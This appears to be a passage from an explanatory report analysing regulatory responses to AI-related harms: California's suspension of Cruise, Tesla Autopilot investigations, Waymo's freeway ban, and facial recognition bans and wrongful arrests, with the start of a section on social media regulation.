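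This account is more favourable to Cruise than the DMV's, and the evidence for it is one-sided. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. In Cruise's favour, the company sent the full video to the federal regulator, NHTSA, within hours of their meeting, and it discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. But in both accounts, Cruise staff met with the DMV, which controlled the company's permit, and did not mention the dragging.

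### The crash or the silence?

The timing doesn't show which of the two grounds mattered more. On 3 October the DMV knew that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian but left the permit in place. It acted after learning that the car had also dragged her and that Cruise had not said so, and it learned both at about the same time.

The suspension of Cruise's permit was to last until the company had corrected both deficiencies. Cruise had a software fix for the dragging within weeks. In its recall notice, it estimated that without the fix a similar collision might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which was more than its driverless cars had ever driven. If this rare, fixable fault had been the only problem, a short suspension would probably have been enough. But a software update could not make the DMV confident that Cruise would fully report the next crash, and the recall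 estimate also came from Cruise.

So the second ground was more than a punishment, because a regulator sees only a small part of what a robotaxi fleet does and relies on the operator for the rest. When the operator leaves out something serious, the regulator has to raise its estimate of every risk it had judged from that operator's data. In the decision rule, the omission raised p, the probability of further harm, for faults unrelated to pulling over. Stopping the fleet also caused only modest disruption, because San Franciscans could still take a taxi or a driverless ride with Waymo. The suspension was not an overreaction, given what the DMV knew on 24 October.

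In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The three penalties came to about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since 2016.

The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month. In 2024 it returned to the road in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, because expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

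GM's explanation is believable but incomplete. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars before the crash, and its main competitor was Waymo, which had kept its permits in the same city under the same regulator. But Cruise had also lost a year of driverless service while Waymo grew, which made further investment look worse. The DMV's order contributed to GM's exit but didn't require it. GM's decision, made more than a year later, is also poor evidence of whether the order was proportionate, because the DMV had left Cruise a way to regain its permits.

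### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot is Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. It steers within a lane and keeps pace with traffic, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. The early warnings about it came from cases in which drivers had stopped watching.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. In September 2017 the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention, but it also found that Autopilot's design had let him ignore the road for too long. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to confine such systems to the roads they were designed for, and to find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention.

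The other five companies replied. Tesla still had not replied by February 2020, when the NTSB finished its investigation of the Mountain View crash. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot had driven under another lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It began a deeper stage on 8 June 2022 and closed the case on 25 April 2024, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024). Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They set aside about half, for instance because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault, and looked for patterns in the remaining 467. These fell into three groups:

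- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid
- 145 in which the car left a slippery road
- 111 in which it left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident

The 467 crashes involved different kinds of failure, including skids on wet roads, and InsideEVs quotes NHTSA's description of the groups. Quartz presented all 467 as crashes in which Tesla's software had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, which does not fit the skids. The clearest evidence of harm was at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role". The death toll was 14, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

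Fourteen deaths don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving would cause 14 deaths in roughly 1.3 billion miles, and Tesla owners had driven billions of miles on Autopilot. The comparison is imperfect because Autopilot miles are mostly on highways, where death rates are lower, and Tesla did not hear about every crash. Still, a ban would have been hard to justify on these numbers.

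The case for a smaller measure, better driver monitoring, was much stronger. NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving the system took over, and that this had led to avoidable crashes. The NTSB had identified the problem in 2017 and asked for a remedy. Uber fitted its test cars with attention monitoring within nine months of its crash. In the decision rule, better monitoring had a small C and might have prevented a good share of the crashes. Waiting until the end of 2023 to require it was an underreaction, whatever Autopilot's overall death rate was.

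Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. It covered more than 2 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver, so owners could keep using Autopilot and did not have to take their cars in.

NHTSA doubted that this was enough. On the day it closed its investigation, it opened another into the recall, because updated cars were still crashing and its own tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

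On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami went further than any regulator had, putting one-third of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla and two-thirds on the driver. In April 2019 the driver had reached down for a dropped phone in Key Largo, Florida, while Autopilot was on. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict gave carmakers a strong financial reason to take foreseeable misuse seriously, but it came more than six years after the crash and did not require Tesla to change any cars.

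California instead challenged the name "Autopilot", after almost ten years of fatal crashes. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the name misled customers, and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. The DMV dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there. NHTSA continued its investigations of Tesla. It had opened one in October 2025 after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, had run red lights.

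### Permits and defects

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, and the states regulate how people use them on the road. A driverless taxi fleet falls under both systems, while a Tesla with a driver falls mainly under the federal one, apart from ordinary traffic law.

| | California permit for driverless cars | Federal law on defects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cars go on the road | The DMV must approve the company's application | The maker certifies that its cars meet federal standards |
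| What the regulator needs in order to act | A finding of imminent hazard, or of misrepresented safety information | Evidence of a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety |
| How quickly it can act | At once, with a hearing afterwards | Usually after months or years of investigation |
| What normally follows | The company stops or restricts its fleet | The maker repairs the cars while owners go on driving them |

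The main difference is who has the burden of proof. Under a permit system, the company has to satisfy the regulator that its cars are safe. Under defect law, NHTSA has to gather evidence of a defect, so doubt favours the company, and a maker that disagrees with a recall order can fight it in court. NHTSA can also close an investigation without settling the matter, as it did with Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason. Tesla did not have to fix anything, even though NHTSA noted that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

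The process would be quicker if NHTSA had a specific rule to enforce. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, NHTSA had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving, or even for automatic emergency braking. It therefore had to argue more generally that Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, and use hundreds of crashes to show that drivers were misusing it in ways Tesla should have expected.

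Which of the two systems applies depends on whether the car needs a human supervisor, and companies have tried to take advantage of this. In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that its cars needed constant supervision, just as Teslas did, and so were not autonomous under state law. The DMV disagreed and cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona, where the Tempe crash happened 15 months later. Uber's argument still had some merit, because a Tesla owner and an Uber test driver had much the same job, and the NTSB found that people in both roles stopped doing it properly.

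Regulators have reasons to treat driverless cars more strictly. No one on board can correct a mistake, and one company can stop the whole fleet with a single instruction. Most Tesla drivers do intervene when they have to, but the law treats a licensed driver as a safeguard that always works. Fleet size also counts for little under the law. Cruise recalled 950 cars and Tesla more than 2 million, so a modest fault in Autopilot could injure more people than a serious one at Cruise.

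The law explains only part of the difference, because Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads with a software update at any time, without waiting for NHTSA to prove anything. Uber stopped its cars before the governor intervened, but it was pausing an experiment that earned it nothing. Tesla would have been taking a feature away from paying customers. After each crash, Tesla could also point to a driver who had agreed to stay alert. Cruise similarly emphasised the other car's role in its crash, but it had no driver to share the blame when its own car then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

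### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. By the following spring, its cars were driving into lanes that road crews had closed. NHTSA counted 13 such cases in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in April and May (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide in May, after several incidents on the 18th, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars for a software update (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo called the May withdrawal voluntary, while California's DMV called it "prior restrictions and corrective actions" without specifying who decided on them (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

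The cars were returning to freeways by 29 July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three of them entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a video of it spread widely on social media. Nobody was hurt in either incident, and Waymo's cars did not hit anything.

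On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway. The department said the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order covers paid service and driverless testing, and it lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can still operate on ordinary streets. It also stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere, but kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

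The DMV had new powers to make such an order. It had proposed them in April 2025, and *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reported their approval on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can restrict the areas, types of road, weather or hours in which a company operates, limit its number of cars, or require a test driver in each vehicle. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", so that phrase in the November announcement was a legal test, though it also made an alarming headline.

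### What 270 million miles can and can't show

Waymo answers its critics with its crash record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian, than it would expect from human drivers.

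The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. Deaths are still too rare to compare usefully, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares the worry that software changes make older miles less relevant. He also told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be many times safer than people, not just somewhat safer, to expand. Waymo's figures can't refute that view, because it is about what the public will accept. The benchmark would have to be very wrong to account for the whole 82% reduction.

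A more basic objection is that the figures don't show how safely the cars handle freeway construction zones. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about six months of the period covered, so most of the miles come from ordinary streets. A fleet can have an excellent average record and still be dangerous in a situation it rarely encounters. The November construction-zone incidents also happened after the figures end in June, and crash statistics don't include a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything.

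The incidents are too few to show reliably how often such an entry would end in a collision. Even if none of the 16 entries in the spring and on 5 November had ended in one, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the collision rate at about one in five. A road worker hit at freeway speed would probably die. The June software update had been meant to correct this fault, so the fault's return was good evidence that Waymo did not yet understand the problem.

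### Was the narrower order better?

A full suspension would probably have led to injuries that the freeway order avoids. Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County by November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Suppose the average ride is five miles and every passenger would otherwise travel with a human driver. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles, so a suspension would add roughly 15 a month. If half of that advantage comes from the company's choice of benchmark, the number is still seven or eight. It would be lower if some passengers took a train or stayed at home.

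The freeway order has much smaller downsides than a full suspension. It makes passengers' journeys longer and moves some risk to city streets, which have more crashes per mile than freeways. But it keeps the cars off freeways, where this particular mistake is most likely to kill someone. On the evidence available in November, it fits the risk better than a full suspension would have.

The freeway restriction would fit less well if the underlying fault also affected driving on ordinary streets. Waymo's cars have also failed to yield to school buses in Austin. A stopped school bus, a row of cones and a police car holding back traffic all temporarily override the normal rules of the road. If Waymo's software has trouble with such exceptions in general, the same weakness exists on ordinary streets, where lower speeds make it less deadly but more pedestrians are nearby. The DMV can ask for data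 on construction zones and emergency scenes on those streets, and should widen the restriction if the cars do badly there.

A similar order would not have worked for Cruise in 2023. Its car had dragged a woman on a city street, and the same could have happened anywhere a pedestrian might end up underneath a car. The useful restriction was to require a person behind the wheel. The suspension came close to that, because Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. The DMV also had less reason to trust what Cruise told it, and regulators usually have to learn from the company where the danger lies before they can write a narrow restriction.

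Waymo's weaker decision may have been to resume carrying passengers on freeways in July, with a correction that failed about three months later. A stricter test beforehand, such as several weeks of driving past real road works with an employee ready to take over, would have caused passengers little inconvenience beyond some slower trips to the airport.

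## Why was facial recognition banned in some cities but little restricted after wrongful arrests?

California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit, but American police need no permit to search for a suspect's face, and no single regulator can order thousands of separate departments to stop. Cities and states make their own rules, and the strictest rules did not come after the worst incidents. San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, more than a year before the public learned that a false match had put someone in jail. By November 2026, at least 15 such arrests had come to light. Most of the rules that followed these arrests were narrow, and Virginia and New Orleans lifted their bans in the meantime.

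### From a photograph to an arrest

A facial recognition search begins with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every face in a database, such as a state's mugshots and driving licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score. An examiner reviews a ranked list of the closest candidates and decides whether any of them could be the suspect. Under most police policies, a match is only a lead, and detectives need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

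Some facial recognition systems list only candidates who score above a similarity threshold, but police may set that threshold to zero in criminal investigations. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US standards agency NIST, explain that the software then returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the offender is in the database. If the offender is not in it, every candidate is innocent. The result then depends on the human examiner, and research has found that people vary widely in how well they compare faces and often do it badly.

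Cases usually go wrong at the next step, the photo lineup. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler report that a tainted lineup seemed to confirm the match in at least seven wrongful arrests. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the victims. The software had picked the person for looking like the suspect, and the other people in the lineup looked less like the suspect, so witnesses understandably chose the lookalike.

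A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a detective thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty person from a lineup 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt to 86%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it rises only to 55%. The identification adds little in the second case because the witness has mostly repeated the software's finding that the faces are similar.

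### The first ban

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition grew out of a mistake by a different technology, an automated licence-plate reader. In 2014 the reader misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traces the ordinance to a review of city policy that began with her arrest. The city spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits.

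San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to ban city departments from using facial recognition. According to the ordinance, as quoted by MeriTalk, the danger facial recognition poses to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". The ordinance also required departments to disclose their existing surveillance equipment and get the board's approval before buying more. The digital rights group EFF supported the ban partly because the software misidentified women and people of colour more often, and said that even a perfectly accurate system could let the government track people in real time. A member of the residents' group Stop Crime SF told a hearing that the ordinance was costly bureaucracy that would do nothing for safety, KQED reported.

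San Francisco's police told the city that they were not using facial recognition at the time of the ban, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*. The ban took away a tool they might have wanted later, but no current investigation depended on it.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Two tests in 2018 had made unequal error rates across demographic groups a national issue. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, with each face labelled by sex and skin type. The table gives the error rates.

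| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The gaps are very large, and the photographs were official portraits, which should have been easy to classify. But the study tested software that guesses someone's sex, not face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues objected that people had widely cited such results as evidence against face recognition.

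The ACLU's test was closer to police work. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the group used Amazon's Rekognition software to build a database of 25,000 arrest photos and search it for every member of Congress. The test used the default settings and cost $12.33. With about 535 members, the 28 false matches amount to one for every 19 people searched, but only about one for every 480,000 pairs of faces compared. Both rates describe the same performance, so a company or a campaigner can cite whichever one suits their case.

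Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If errors were equally likely for everyone, a share that high would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The test was therefore decent evidence of unequal error rates in one product at one setting. Amazon objected that police should use a much stricter setting than the default.

The strongest evidence came in December 2019, seven months after San Francisco's vote, when Grother and colleagues published tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Rates of false positives, in which the software links two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Rates of false negatives, in which it fails to link two images of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On American mugshots, false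 positives were most common for American Indians, and also elevated for Black and Asian people. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, Black women had higher rates of false positives. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) highlights this result because such errors can lead to false accusations.

Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. A police department needs to know how its own software performs, and an industry-wide average is little help. The study also left out images from surveillance video, a common source of the images police submit for searches.

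San Francisco therefore acted on fairly weak evidence about errors. But a ban does little harm in the short run if the police are not using the technology, and the supervisors could repeal it if better evidence appeared. Under the decision rule, a measure can be justified when C is small, even if p is very uncertain. That argument would have been weaker in a city whose detectives already relied on face searches.

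### The companies' pauses

Further restrictions came after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Facial recognition played no part in the killing, but protests against police violence spread across the country. EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) records how three suppliers responded within one week of June. IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition software on 8 June, and Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year on 10 June. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police "until we have a national law in place" (quoted in Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020).

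The first publicly known wrongful arrest, that of Robert Williams in Detroit, made the news about two weeks after the pauses, so it cannot have prompted them.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 without explaining why, according to Computer Weekly. But police could easily buy from other companies. Detroit's software came from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, and by 2022 Clearview AI counted more than 3,100 American agencies among its customers. In the decision rule, e was low because a halt by three sellers prevents few wrongful arrests while their competitors keep selling. Amazon's pause also had limits, since journalists found in January 2024 that a Justice Department inventory included the FBI's use of Rekognition.

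### Which bans lasted

Metz reported in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that cities and states passed roughly two dozen bans of various kinds on facial recognition between 2019 and 2022, many of them in 2020. Most of the bans seem to have survived, since Yu and Wessler still count more than 20 jurisdictions that have banned police use. Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco have bans.

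Virginia's ban on the use of facial recognition by local and campus police lasted one year, from July 2021 to July 2022. The law that replaced it let officers search for people they reasonably suspected of a crime, and for victims, witnesses and unidentified bodies. It still barred surveillance (WTVR, *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology*, 2022). It also required software to have scored at least 98% for true positives in NIST's tests (Plural, *SB 741*, 2022). That score measures how often software finds someone who is in the database. Because wrongful arrests come from false positives, a program could meet the requirement and still match many innocent people who look like the suspect.

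New Orleans partly reversed its ban in less than two years. In November 2020 a local news site revealed that the police had been using facial recognition despite years of denials, and the city council banned it the next month (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020)). Homicide reports then rose by 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban (Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022)). In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow searches in violent crime cases.

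The rise in murders was a good reason to look for better ways to solve them, but it was not evidence that face searches would help. The ACLU of Louisiana, which opposed the repeal, reported that both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no such evidence. Three council members then tried to add safeguards. They dropped the main one, which required a judge to approve each search beforehand, because judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022)).

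Police have also found ways around the rules. Virginia's ban did not cover the state police, who could run searches for local officers. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In New Orleans a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, owned the cameras, kept the list of suspects and sent officers live alerts when a camera detected a match. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* argues that this clearly broke the 2022 ordinance, which allowed only searches in specific cases.

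In 2025, a New Orleans council member proposed legalizing the live facial recognition system, but withdrew the ordinance that August (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). The police had reportedly paused the system's alerts, but Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, found that the alerts were still operating in April 2026.

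### The wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. A Kentucky case that reached a federal judge in November 2026 brings the count to 15.

| Arrest | Person | Police behind the case |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey |
| July 2019 | Michael Oliver | Detroit |
| January 2020 | Robert Williams | Detroit |
| June 2021 | Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties |
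| August 2021 | Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis |
| March 2022 | Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police |
| November 2022 | Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana |
| February 2023 | Porcha Woodruff | Detroit |
| September 2023 | Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada |
| 2024 | Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky |
| August 2024 | Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida |
| October 2024 | Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix |
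| April 2025 | Trevis Williams | New York City |
| July 2025 | Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota |
| August 2025 | Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida |

Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. All of these figures are minimums because, according to the AI Incident Database, police have often not told defendants that they used a face search. Parks was arrested three months before San Francisco's ban, but the public did not hear of the arrest until late 2020.

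Many of the mistakes were easy to catch. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Parks's case, the police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results, which would have pointed to someone else.

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where someone was stealing from bank accounts. A bank investigator sent a picture of the thief to a national email list, and a member ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives thought the two photographs looked alike and obtained warrants without checking where she had been. She spent six months in jail. The police had not run the search, and police in the first county did not know who had.

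Most of the consequences came through lawsuits, often years later. Robert Williams's case changed police practice in Detroit, but only in 2024. Killinger's case against Reno now depends on how the city trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). Dillon sued in June 2026. Lipps is seeking $10 million from Fargo and a detective (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). The ACLU wrote to three Maryland police departments about Kimberlee Williams nearly five years after her arrest.

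Osorio's case could affect police in more places. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage, which gives other officers a personal reason to be careful. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable.

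These arrests led to so few restrictions partly because they could be blamed on police mistakes rather than on the technology. When the ACLU sued Detroit in 2021, supporters of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake. Detectives had also ignored clear signs that they had the wrong person, so a police chief could blame them and keep using the software. That view was defensible when only three cases were publicly known, but it became much harder to defend as unconnected departments made the same mistake, often despite their own policies that a match was only a lead.

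### Detroit's narrower remedy

Detroit had such a policy from 2019. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and prohibited arrests based on a match alone. Police still arrested Woodruff in 2023 because a witness had picked her from a lineup, which nominally gave the detective evidence beyond the match.

The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 closed that gap. Williams had come under suspicion over watches stolen from a shop in 2018. The person who picked his photo from a lineup had not been there during the theft and had only seen the security video. The city paid him $300,000 (White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The ACLU of Michigan summarises the new rules:

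- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup at all without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

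Examiners must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a search less reliable, such as a poor image. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit police ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. The police attribute the drop to the new rules. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) recorded no searches that breached policy in 2026 up to 5 April.

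No new wrongful arrest has come to light in Detroit since the settlement, but it is too early to conclude that the rules have made each search safer. The police ran 115 searches in 2020 and about 100 in 2023. If they ran 100 a year from 2019 to 2023, the three known wrongful arrests amount to about one per 170 searches. At that rate, there was about an 80% chance that the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to no wrongful arrests, even if the rules made each search no safer. The drop in searches is a more certain benefit, because every search is a chance to arrest the wrong person.

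Nobody can say what harm, if any, the fall in searches did. About 60% of the 2020 searches produced a possible match, but the department does not know how many led to an arrest or a conviction. It finished the audit of old cases but had not given BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

### Live cameras

Detectives in Detroit search for one face after a crime, while live facial recognition checks everyone who passes a camera against a list of wanted people, so it affects far more people who aren't suspected of anything.

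Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. Police may search recorded footage under separate rules, including one that prevents them from taking legal action against someone solely because of the software's output.

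British police routinely use live facial recognition cameras, though Britain has no dedicated law on them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used them unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force revised its policy and kept using the cameras. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live cameras in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts among more than 3 million faces scanned. A false alert usually leads to a short conversation with an officer. Some people have found this humiliating, but officers can check the person's identity on the spot, a chance Kimberlee Williams did not have. The government opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025.

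The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, and city bans do not bind federal agencies. Immigration officers have used a phone app to scan people's faces in the street since 2025, and they can do so even in a city that prohibits its own police from using facial recognition to search a mugshot database.

### Is a ban worth its cost?

Supporters of bans can reasonably argue that police may not follow narrower rules. Police in New Orleans concealed their searches, then used live alerts that the new ordinance did not allow. A ban is easier to enforce than a list of permitted uses, though the bans in Virginia and San Francisco also had gaps. People who object to mass tracking as a violation of rights will want a ban however accurate the software becomes.

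Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition are Black. Unequal error rates are one likely reason, but exposure is another. All but four of the people Detroit police searched for with the software in 2020 were Black. Better algorithms would not correct that imbalance, and even software with equal error rates would have put mostly Black people at risk.

Opponents of bans point out that the software has improved. The best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents suppliers, noted that only four of 116 algorithms in NIST's mugshot tests had false match rates above 1% for any demographic group. But at a 1% rate, comparing one probe with 1.6 million mugshots would produce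 16,000 false matches. Even excellent software will rank innocent lookalikes first if the offender is not in the database and the police have set no minimum similarity score.

The main benefit of face searches is solving crimes, but the evidence that they do so is poor. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would make investigations slower and more expensive, which is plausible. Detectives can also use the software to identify trafficking victims and bodies. But Detroit spent almost $2.4 million on the technology without recording how many convictions it helped to secure. Without such figures, neither supporters nor opponents of a complete ban can show whether it does more harm than good.

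The case for requiring independent evidence before a lineup or an arrest does not depend on those figures. Such a rule would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests. Police could still run facial recognition searches, and the extra work is often as simple as checking whether the suspect was in the state. Whether or not bans are justified, Detroit underreacted. It had good reason to adopt the rule by the summer of 2020, when two of its wrongful arrests were public, but it waited four years and arrested Woodruff in the meantime.

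Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Indiana has put protections similar to Detroit's into state law, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants. Alabama's 2022 law prohibits arrests based on a match alone (Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans* (2022)). Detroit's old policy had the same prohibition, but it did not protect Woodruff from a lineup built around a lookalike.

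## Why did repeated social media scandals bring so little law, and then age bans?

A wrongful arrest has an identifiable victim and a police force that has to answer for it. When a teenager who uses social media becomes depressed, it is much harder to tell whether the platform, other users or something else was responsible. American law also shields the companies from many lawsuits. Congress held hearings on most of Facebook's scandals between 2018 and 2021, but the only change it made to platforms' liability in those years was a narrow, unrelated law on sex trafficking. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms, and dozens of other governments have since considered similar limits.

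### Why American platforms are hard to regulate

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated its message boards. The ruling made it legally safer not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, websites are generally not liable for what their users post, even if they remove some posts. There are exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Courts soon applied the protection even to companies that had been told about a harmful post and left it up.

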